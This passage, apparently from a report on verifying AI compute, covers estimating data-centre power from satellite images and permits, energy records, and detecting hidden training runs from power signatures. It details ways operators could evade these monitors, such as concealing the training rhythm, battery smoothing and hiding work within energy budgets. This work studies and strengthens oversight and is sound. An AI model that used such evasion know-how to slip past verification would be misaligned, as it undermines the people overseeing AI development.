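Engineers call the overhead power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It is the power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. For the share of the server, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, where the computing equipment as a whole needs about 1.74 times the chips' own rated power. Nvidia rates each of those chips at about 1,200 watts. For a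 one-gigawatt site owned by a large cloud company:

- Power per chip with its share of the equipment: 1,200 × 1.74 ≈ 2,090 watts.
- With cooling and distribution: 2,090 × 1.2 ≈ 2,510 watts.
- Chips: 1 billion watts ÷ 2,510 ≈ 400,000.

The site has the computing power of a million H100s, counting each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s. It could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this estimate.

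| Assumption changed | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | 1.0 million |
| PUE is 1.4 | 340,000 | 870,000 |
| The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment | 480,000 | 1.2 million |
| The gigawatt is average use, and equipment runs at 80% of its rated power | 500,000 | 1.3 million |
| The chips are H100s, at 1.6 kilowatts each including cooling | 625,000 | 625,000 |

The type of chip matters most. A site full of H100s would hold more chips than one full of Blackwells but do much less computing. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building holds, it infers the type from its estimates of what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

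Even a company's own chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's "GB200" is a unit containing two Blackwell chips, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000 chips.

### Sizing a site from above

Epoch AI finds most sites through announcements, news reports and existing databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

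Analysts estimate a site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans, which requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity and then into power. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to count fans, but frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

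Permits can fill some of the gaps. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and size. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though this is becoming less true at the largest AI sites. Company statements sometimes give the site's power or number of chips directly.

The cooling model has performed well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, while the water flow in a permit document implies about 212 megawatts. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates from different evidence ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a PUE of 1.4, that would power about 50,000 Blackwell chips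 per building.

The same approach at first produced a large overestimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. In November 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site was 369 megawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which republishes Epoch AI's list.

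Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of one gigawatt, the range is about 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts. Errors at new sites could be larger, because the researchers tuned the cooling model using some of the figures they tested it against. Uncertainty about the type of chip adds further error.

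Competent analysts can also disagree about the same site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says that Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't easily find out why the rankings differ.

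Epoch AI's database listed 96 sites on 18 November 2026, of which 76 were at least partly running. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power in use, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. More than half is therefore probably missing from the database, mostly for innocent reasons. The database concentrates on large sites, leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and is more complete for the United States than for other countries.

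### Official energy data

Utilities measure the electricity they supply to large customers, often at least hourly, but normally share those readings only with the customer. Governments collect and publish much coarser figures.

| Data | Place | Time | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter readings | One site | Hourly or finer | The utility and its customer |
| US grid demand | A whole grid region | Hourly | Everyone |
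| US electricity sales (Form EIA-861) | A utility, by broad class of customer | Yearly | Everyone |
| Proposed US survey (Form EIA-872) | Sites of at least 1 megawatt | Yearly | The statistics agency, with only totals published |
| EU data-centre database | Sites of at least 500 kilowatts | Yearly | EU and national officials, with only totals published |
| Proposed EU labels | Sites of at least 500 kilowatts | Yearly | Everyone |

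The American figures come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The agency acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures data centres' electricity use. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA, 2026). It asked each company for figures on at least one site. In a letter answering senators' questions, the agency's head described the pilots as a step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey".

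On 27 November, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027. The notice did not specify whether companies would have to reply. The agency is accepting comments until 26 January.

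Even a complete survey would be of limited use to a verifier. A confidentiality law restricts the data to statistical purposes, so the agency would publish only totals, and another regulator could not normally obtain one site's figures to check its owner's claims. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to make reporting mandatory and more detailed, mainly to help grid operators plan.

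Grid regulators are starting to collect information on individual large customers. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more, including in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States. According to the same report, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would require the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861.

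In October, the Department of Energy asked for a way to "continuously track" whether large projects in PJM enter service or are delayed, reduced or cancelled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). It wanted the right customers to pay for new power plants. A dated record of when each site started drawing power would also help a verifier who was allowed to see it.

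The EU already collects yearly figures for individual sites, but it keeps them secret. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that the Commission had adopted a confidentiality clause almost word for word from proposals by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. The clause also blocks freedom-of-information requests. A Commission official replied that confidentiality had always been part of the plan. In May, thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause.

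The records are also incomplete. Only about 770 data centres, 36% of those that should report, had done so by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. An operator missing from the database is therefore more likely to have simply not filed than to be hiding something.

On 21 September, the Commission proposed public labels for individual data centres, with the first due in 2027. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) summarises the July draft, in which the label grades a site from A to G on its PUE and its water use. An A grade means a PUE of at most 1.15, so a verifier could use the label in place of one of the assumptions in the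 conversion above. The summary does not list total electricity use among the label's items, and the draft exempts data centres that support defence.

### Tracing Anthropic's power

A verifier who wants one company's total has to find all the sites it uses. The Better Data Center Project, which studies the environmental effects of data centres, tried this for Anthropic in *How AI is powered* (2026). It started from reports that Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts of capacity by October, then matched contracts with named data centres, and the data centres with the power plants likely to supply them.

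The project could trace only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of the contracted power to particular sites, which leaves between a third and three-fifths without a known location. The 3.7-gigawatt difference between the low and high figures would power about 3.7 million H100-equivalents if Blackwell chips were used, or three times Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Most of this capacity is for later use. To estimate current use, a verifier could start with the New Carlisle campus, which Epoch AI estimates at 1,037 megawatts today and expects to reach 2,310 megawatts by March 2028.

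Converting capacity into electricity use adds more uncertainty. The project estimates that Anthropic's sites could emit between 17 and 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. It attributes the range to not knowing the sites' average power use, which depends on cooling needs and how busy the chips are. A factor of two may be good enough for estimating pollution, which was the project's aim, but a developer could hide a very large training run in a gap that wide.

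### Private generators and shared buildings

About a quarter of the contracted power that the project traced, or 2.5 gigawatts, will come from gas generators at the data centres. A verifier with only utility records, even complete ones, would miss this power, which is enough for about a million Blackwell chips. Such direct supply is becoming more common. The Better Data Center Project has counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity that would supply data centres directly.

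Private generation also leaves records. The generators need air-quality permits, and researchers identified gas turbines at Abilene in satellite images. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion. But a generator's rated capacity doesn't reliably show how much electricity it produces, because owners install spares and may use the generators only when the grid is short of power. If a site has both a grid connection and turbines, adding the two capacities could count the same demand twice. To measure actual use, a verifier would need meter readings or records of the gas burned.

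Shared sites cause a different problem, because the site's electricity meter records all users' consumption together. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, a 946-megawatt site in Memphis, but does not give each company's share of the power. If a verifier's estimate of Anthropic's share were wrong by ten percentage points, the error would be about 95 megawatts, enough to power over 30,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips could complete a run of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days.

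At other sites, even the identity of the users is uncertain. Epoch AI marks OpenAI as only a "likely" user of Fairwater and calls Google DeepMind's use of a site in Pryor, Oklahoma "speculative". Rental agreements for particular buildings are often secret. A verifier could ask the owner for readings from the meters inside the building, but would then be relying on the provider's records again.

### Could someone hide a large site?

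Satellite images and power records can also give evidence on subgoal 2B, the absence of undeclared data centres, but how useful they are depends on the size of the site. The table assumes Blackwell chips, a PUE of 1.2, 40% utilisation and Epoch AI's rough cost of $30 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | Chips | Largest run in ninety days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 4,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $300 million |
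| 33 megawatts | 13,000 | 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion |
| 100 megawatts | 40,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $3 billion |
| 1 gigawatt | 400,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | $30 billion |

Parshall's threshold for easy detection by satellite was about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI, which uses satellite images to find data centres, warns that it could miss many below 100 megawatts. Both can be right, because a building may be clearly visible in a satellite image without anyone looking at that image or recognising what the building is. In the United States alone, the EIA expects about 1,400 responses from data centres of 1 megawatt or more, most of which are probably not involved in training large models.

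A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's SB 53 applies, can now be done at a site of about 33 megawatts. That is above Parshall's threshold but well below the size at which Epoch AI is confident of finding sites. A determined developer could also choose a design that is hard to recognise. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. In China, substations are often inside a building. A factory that already used a lot of electricity would disguise both the power lines and the demand.

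A gigawatt site is harder to hide because construction takes many months and needs thousands of tonnes of equipment, a very large power supply and tens of billions of dollars. Suppliers, local officials and neighbours would know that something was being built, and journalists have found several such sites before Epoch AI did. A verifier can also check archived satellite images, so an owner who avoids attention during construction could still be caught a year later. In a country with public permits and a free press, a site of several hundred megawatts would probably not stay secret for long. For a site of roughly 30 to 100 megawatts, discovery would depend much more on whether anyone was searching in the right place.

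Epoch AI's 46% coverage is the share of the world's AI computing power that its researchers have listed. The owners of the listed sites were mostly not trying to hide them, so the figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site. A fairer test of detection would give analysts images of a large region and ask them to find AI sites whose locations the organisers already knew.

A developer might be able to add computing power without a new building. If it replaced the H100s in a known one-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips, the site's computing power would rise by about 60% for the same electricity. The site would need new servers and probably new cooling, but its power supply could stay the same, and satellite images might show little change. To detect the upgrade, a verifier would have to compare the power figures with delivery records or visit the site.

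### What energy totals leave out

Suppose a verifier has a reliable monthly electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips. Over thirty days the site averaged 800 megawatts and used 576 gigawatt-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier could use the bill to refute a claim that the site had done ten times as much computation that month. But the chips could have used the electricity for one large training run, answering customers, AI agents doing the company's own research, or any mixture of these.

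Even if the verifier assumed that all of the electricity went to inference, it could not tell how much work the models had done. ARI cites estimates of 0.24 to 3 watt-hours per query, depending on the method, so the monthly total could represent anywhere from about 190 billion to 2.4 trillion queries.

Hourly readings look more promising but may still fail to distinguish customer use from training. Customers' demand often rises during the day and falls at night, while a training run can continue around the clock, but an operator has good reason to fill the quiet hours with other work. If customers use 600 megawatts in the afternoon and 300 at night, and the operator gives the spare 300 to experiments each night, the hourly readings stay nearly flat, much as they would if the site only trained models. A site serving customers on several continents might have little daily variation to begin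 with, and hot afternoons increase cooling demand regardless of what the chips are doing.

Internal inference is even harder to separate from work for customers, because the chips use about the same electricity whoever sent the request. More frequent meter readings would not help with that, but they might help to tell training from inference. The chips in a training run often pause and resume together within seconds, and an hourly average hides the resulting swings in power use.

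## Telling training from inference by its power pattern

In a large training run, the chips' power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, in step across chips. Power use also fluctuates during inference, but mostly out of step. With a fast enough meter, a verifier could use this difference for workload classification, which means judging from outside signs whether chips are training, running inference or doing something else.

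### Why training power pulses

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. Each chip processes its part of a batch of data, then the chips exchange results so that they can all apply the same update to the model. The chips use more power while calculating than while waiting for data from each other. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this cycle to study its effect on power grids. Based on published measurements, they assumed that the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times per second and that power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronise.

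The drop can be much larger. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while communicating. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the same problem in jobs on tens of thousands of chips.

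A meter outside the building can pick up these swings because the chips' power use rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts at the same moments, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total typically varies by only 300 × √10,000 watts, or 30 kilowatts.

Inference is usually closer to the second case. A server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so its steps vary in length, and separate servers don't wait for each other. The power fluctuations therefore spread over many frequencies instead of concentrating at one.

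### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the training rhythm in a whole site's power use. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Each cycle takes as long as the slowest chip needs, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the entire run for seconds or hours. A test for a single fixed frequency then loses the signal.

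Their detector uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It works in three steps:

- It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long.
- In each frame, it measures how strong the fluctuations are at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
- It picks one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

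path score = (sum of log strengths along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Because of the penalty, the path can follow a slowly drifting rhythm but gains little by jumping between random peaks. The detector reports training if the score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that only 1% of simulated periods without a large training run would exceed it.

Tests of the detector simulated sites where one job, either training or inference, used 90% of the AI power and several small training jobs shared the rest. The detector found at least 96% of the large training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A conventional test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

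At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, since a day has 288 such periods. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues multiply the evidence from successive periods and raise an alarm only when the product passes 1,000. This should keep the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% per run, however long the verifier watches.

All of these results come from simulations. The training model is based on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu could not test it against data from large AI sites because companies keep those data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real power traces. If real inference is more regular than it is in their model, the detector will raise more false alarms.

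### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator who knew about the detector could try to hide the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to hide it, and the detector still found nearly every run in most cases. The most effective method hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of those runs at a 0.1% false-alarm rate per run. Watching for longer would catch few of the other 13%, because nearly all of them produced too little evidence for this test ever to flag them.

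The strongest forms of concealment also make training less efficient. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, they needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same performance. The form that was hardest to detect needed 93% more, or 81% more with tuned training settings. Llama 3.1 405B is over 10,000 times larger than that model, so the extra compute needed by a leading developer could be quite different.

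If the 93% did hold for large models, concealing a run of 10^26 FLOP would increase the compute it needs from about 70 million H100-hours to about 135 million. The run would be harder to detect from its power use but easier to find through compute accounting, because the operator would have almost twice as many chip-hours to explain.

### Why the verifier needs its own meter

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, its detection rate in the simulations fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Longer averages also make detection harder, because if the rhythm repeats once a second, a one-second average covers a whole cycle and the highs and lows cancel out. Two readings a second may be slightly too few, since a meter that filters out fluctuations too fast for it to record properly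 would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Hourly utility readings are therefore useless for this purpose, and even the operator's own records may be too coarse. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Blackwell chips. Meta's system there reads power every one to three seconds, which is enough to prevent overloads but too slow for the detector. Even with all of those readings, a verifier could not look for a rhythm of one cycle a second.

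The verifier would have to install its own meter on the site's power cables and protect it from tampering. The equipment is fairly simple, but the verifier would need the operator's permission or a legal right to enter the site. A utility or statistics agency could hand over electricity totals without either.

In some runs, power rises and falls much more slowly. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment on a power trace whose largest dips were about 22 seconds apart, and *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) reports a chip whose power rose and fell about every 20 seconds. Meta's readings would be frequent enough to record such a cycle, but the cycle is outside the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could extend this range by analysing longer frames.

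### Measuring individual chips

Other researchers have measured single chips, which gives a verifier more detail but requires far more access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their software had not seen before.

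A chip working alone doesn't wait for others, so this method doesn't depend on the site-wide rhythm. The clearest sign of training is a short dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. Power dips because the chip mostly moves data to and from memory during the update, which takes less power than calculating.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second is enough because the software tracks how the nine measurements change together, typically over 30 seconds, and doesn't need to detect each cycle.

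Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of the signature matching that Baker and colleagues proposed. The verifier first records the chip's current while it does the declared work, then looks for anything that departs from the recording. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods containing training, although Kimpson had given it no examples of training.

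| Study | What it measures | Readings a second | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | 2 or more | Simulated sites |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 10 million | 1,610 recordings from one H200 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from inside each chip | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip models |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | 200,000 | 23 hours of recordings from one H200 |

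Disguised training is harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari's software detected only 43–87% of training under the hardest disguises when it had no earlier examples of the particular disguise. With examples to learn from, it detected all of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried. For the fourth they caught 48–88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after adding a rule to detect the dip in power during updates. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

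The operator's software also reports the measurements from inside the chip, so a dishonest operator could send invented figures. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this, but nobody has yet built a complete system of that kind. An external sensor avoids the problem, but the verifier would have to fit one to every server it wanted to check and keep the operator from interfering with it.

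Kimpson's check also depends on a complete, uncorrupted recording. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the verifier would notice the mistake. If the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. The verifier can test the monitor on work it knows is training, but this does not expose every kind of corruption.

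A large site would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's software misclassified about 3% of other work as training. If 100,000 chips were running only inference, roughly 3,000 would appear to be training at any given time. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip, a rate that would produce over 11,000 an hour on 100,000 chips. No verifier could investigate each one, so it would have to look for many more alarms than usual. A hidden run on 33,000 chips would probably stand out, but a run on 1,000 might not.

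### What an alarm proves

The site-level detector looks for a regular power cycle, which things other than training can also cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including a program that repeats a non-AI calculation, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and the hardware's own power control. Software more elaborate than the basic detector mislabelled each of them as training in at least 97% of cases.

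Experts disagree about how regular inference is. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not create training-like patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a research review, says that coordinated inference can also cause rapid fluctuations across many chips. Both may be right about different kinds of inference. Customers send requests at irregular times, but a developer that tests a model on a million questions can process them in equal batches. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such bulk work may have a training-like cycle. Heavy internal inference could therefore cause more false alarms than serving customers does. A verifier would need other evidence before accusing anyone, perhaps from re-running a sample of the declared work.

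The detector is most useful at a site that the operator has declared to be for inference only. At a site where the developer openly trains models, it would correctly detect training, but it could not establish whether the power pattern came from a declared run or an undeclared one, or how large the run was.

Measuring total energy use doesn't settle how much work a machine did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much undeclared work an operator could add without exceeding the energy that the declared work might plausibly have used. The operator controls much of what determines the energy per operation, including the numerical precision. On Nvidia A100 chips, they found a way to hide work equal to at least 41% of what the machine could do at full speed. In the worst case, energy measurements could not rule out hidden work equal to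 116% of that capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. With strict extra conditions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Data-centre owners have good reasons to remove the rhythm even if they have nothing to hide. Rapid swings in power demand can damage generators and other grid equipment, and Jensen and colleagues report that some proposed data centres have failed to get approval because of these swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that would limit how strongly a site's demand may oscillate.

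Several companies already smooth their power draw. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's smoothing software "completely mitigated" the pulses from training across the site and slowed the work by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software for its own training jobs. A faint rhythm might remain in power draw that looks flat on a chart, but nobody has tested the detector on data from a site that uses smoothing.

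Batteries could remove the signal more thoroughly. A large enough battery can discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while they communicate, so that the meter outside records a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips. The verifier could also measure the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training run.

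Either arrangement is fairly simple if one energy store serves the whole building. Jensen and colleagues designed their store to go in each rack or row of racks, and tested a prototype at 10 kilowatts. If operators put batteries inside the racks, a verifier would need many meters close to the chips and would lose much of the advantage of measuring at the site's power cables. The verifier also could not treat smoothing as a sign of guilt, because honest operators may soon have to install smoothing equipment.

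### Training that does not move in step

The site-level detector looks for synchronous training, in which all the chips wait for each other in every cycle. In asynchronous training, groups of chips work more independently. Each group's power use may still rise and fall rhythmically, but if the groups fall out of step, their swings partly cancel. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one loosely timed run with no other jobs at the site, and detected it in 47–100% of cases, depending on the software they used. They exclude fully asynchronous training from their main results.

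Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because much of the work is generating the model's attempts at a task, which is itself inference. In the European Commission's example of training on the best 10 of 100 samples, generation takes 77% of the operations. Its share of chip time would be larger if the chips ran less efficiently while generating. For example, the share would be 93% if utilisation were 10% for generation and 40% for training.

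If separate chips handled generation and training, only about 7% of them would show the signs of training. In a 50-megawatt run, that would be roughly 3.5 megawatts, which would be easy to miss among the power fluctuations of the other chips. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the main job always accounted for at least a fifth of the AI power. If the same chips alternated between generating and training, the rhythm might appear for a while and then stop. Nobody knows how well the methods would work in either case, because none of the four studies tested reinforcement learning.

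Sensors on individual chips might still identify the 7% that update the model, but the other 93% would register as inference, which is what they are physically running. A developer could then report most of a reinforcement-learning run as internal inference without contradicting any power reading. A verifier would have to trace where those chips' outputs went to find out that they were helping to train a new model.

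## Auditing how a company divides its compute

A verifier needs the developer's own records to trace where those outputs went and to separate internal inference from customers' use. Electricity readings and cloud bills can't separate the two when both run on the same chips. The developer's systems normally record who sent each request so that the company can bill its customers. But an auditor who starts from those records is relying on the company being audited, so most of the work is testing the records against other evidence.

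The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed auditing how a company divides its compute through Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Lifland made the general case on 10 November 2026. A week later, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) set out a procedure in which a company logs every job, sorts and adds up the jobs, and publishes the result for an outside auditor to verify.

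The group's main aim is to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail". Auditors could also use the same records to check what a company says about its internal AI use.

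### Logging every job

The company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Work | Who is responsible | What the job used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
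| Customer inference | The customer's account or access key | Model, tokens and usually the text | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An access key | Model, tokens and usually the text | Whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | A named owner | Model, tokens and usually the text | The work it monitors |

The links could help with the problem that power readings cannot solve. When a model attempts tasks for reinforcement learning, the entry for that inference records that the output went into training. When an AI agent launches an experiment, the entries for the agent's inference and for the experiment link to each other. An auditor could therefore start from a new model and work back to the inference that helped produce it.

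An auditor can distinguish internal inference from customers' use by the access key, a code that a program sends with each request. The auditor hardly needs the key for a model with no customers, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because all use is internal. But when a company both sells and uses a model, the auditor has to rely on keys that the company itself issues.

### From the log to a published split

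The company next converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much compute was idle. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the result for a hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents, and a second version in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research. The chip-hours below cover two weeks.

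| Use | Share | Chip-hours | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 64 million | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output also feeding into training | 2% | 7 million | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 13 million | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 215 million | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 13 million | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 24 million | 7% |

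Dean and Larsen define internal inference as a category that includes evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement-learning attempts, but the example divides it between the two kinds of research instead of giving it its own line. The public would therefore learn that 64% went to capabilities research, but not how much of that went to running AI agents and how much to training. An auditor could get the figure for internal inference from the log, and a company could easily publish it as an extra line.

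Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the compute split every two weeks, with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category belonged in it, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's description.

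Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute in a document where false statements are punishable. A company could first include the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them to its financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen accept that executives might still lie, or that staff might deceive the executives, but they expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to order a good deal of internal checking.

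### Joining the log to outside totals

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see was used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the first task is mostly subgoal 1A, and the second combines 2A and 2B.

For the second task, the auditor can compare the log's total with the evidence from earlier sections. If the hypothetical company logged 336 million chip-hours, including idle time, but its cloud providers confirmed 350 million, the auditor would ask about the missing 14 million. If the providers confirmed only 320 million, the company may have counted some jobs twice or left a supplier off its list. The auditor can use filings, chip purchases and electricity use to check whether the supplier list is plausible, though these are much less precise than invoices.

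Auditors can also check individual lines of the split against other data. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so meters inside the building could test the claim that 7% of the compute was idle. The compute reported for customers should be consistent with sales. If the company added 20 million chip-hours of internal inference to the 64 million used for customers, its revenue per chip-hour would appear to fall by about a quarter.

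Free users would make the sales check less reliable because they use compute without paying. Price cuts and less efficient models can also lower revenue per chip-hour. To avoid the problem of prices, the auditor could compare the number of tokens in the log with the number on customers' bills. The auditor could also write to a sample of business customers to confirm their use, just as financial auditors routinely ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe.

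An auditor that samples entries from the log and looks for supporting evidence can find false entries but not missing ones. To find missing jobs, it has to sample from an outside list, by picking a chip and an hour from a provider's records and asking the company which job was running.

### Re-running a sample

Even a complete log could contain false descriptions of the work. The auditor can check an entry by rerunning the job with the model, code and inputs it lists and comparing the outputs. For a long training run, the auditor would repeat only a short stretch between two saved copies of the model, since repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original.

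A matching result is good evidence that the logged job would have produced the logged output. Repeating the job also shows roughly how many chip-hours it needs on similar equipment, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the utilisation, which is the weak term in the three accounting methods described earlier. The auditor can also read the code to judge whether the company put the job in the right category.

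As with chip inspections, the sample can be small. If false entries make up 1% of the logged chip-hours and the auditor samples in proportion to chip-hours, about 300 re-runs give a 95% chance of selecting at least one false entry. If they make up 6%, about 50 give the same chance.

However, re-running a request does not show who made it, because a model gives the same answer to a customer and to an employee. The auditor still needs access keys, bills and customers' confirmations to tell whose request it was.

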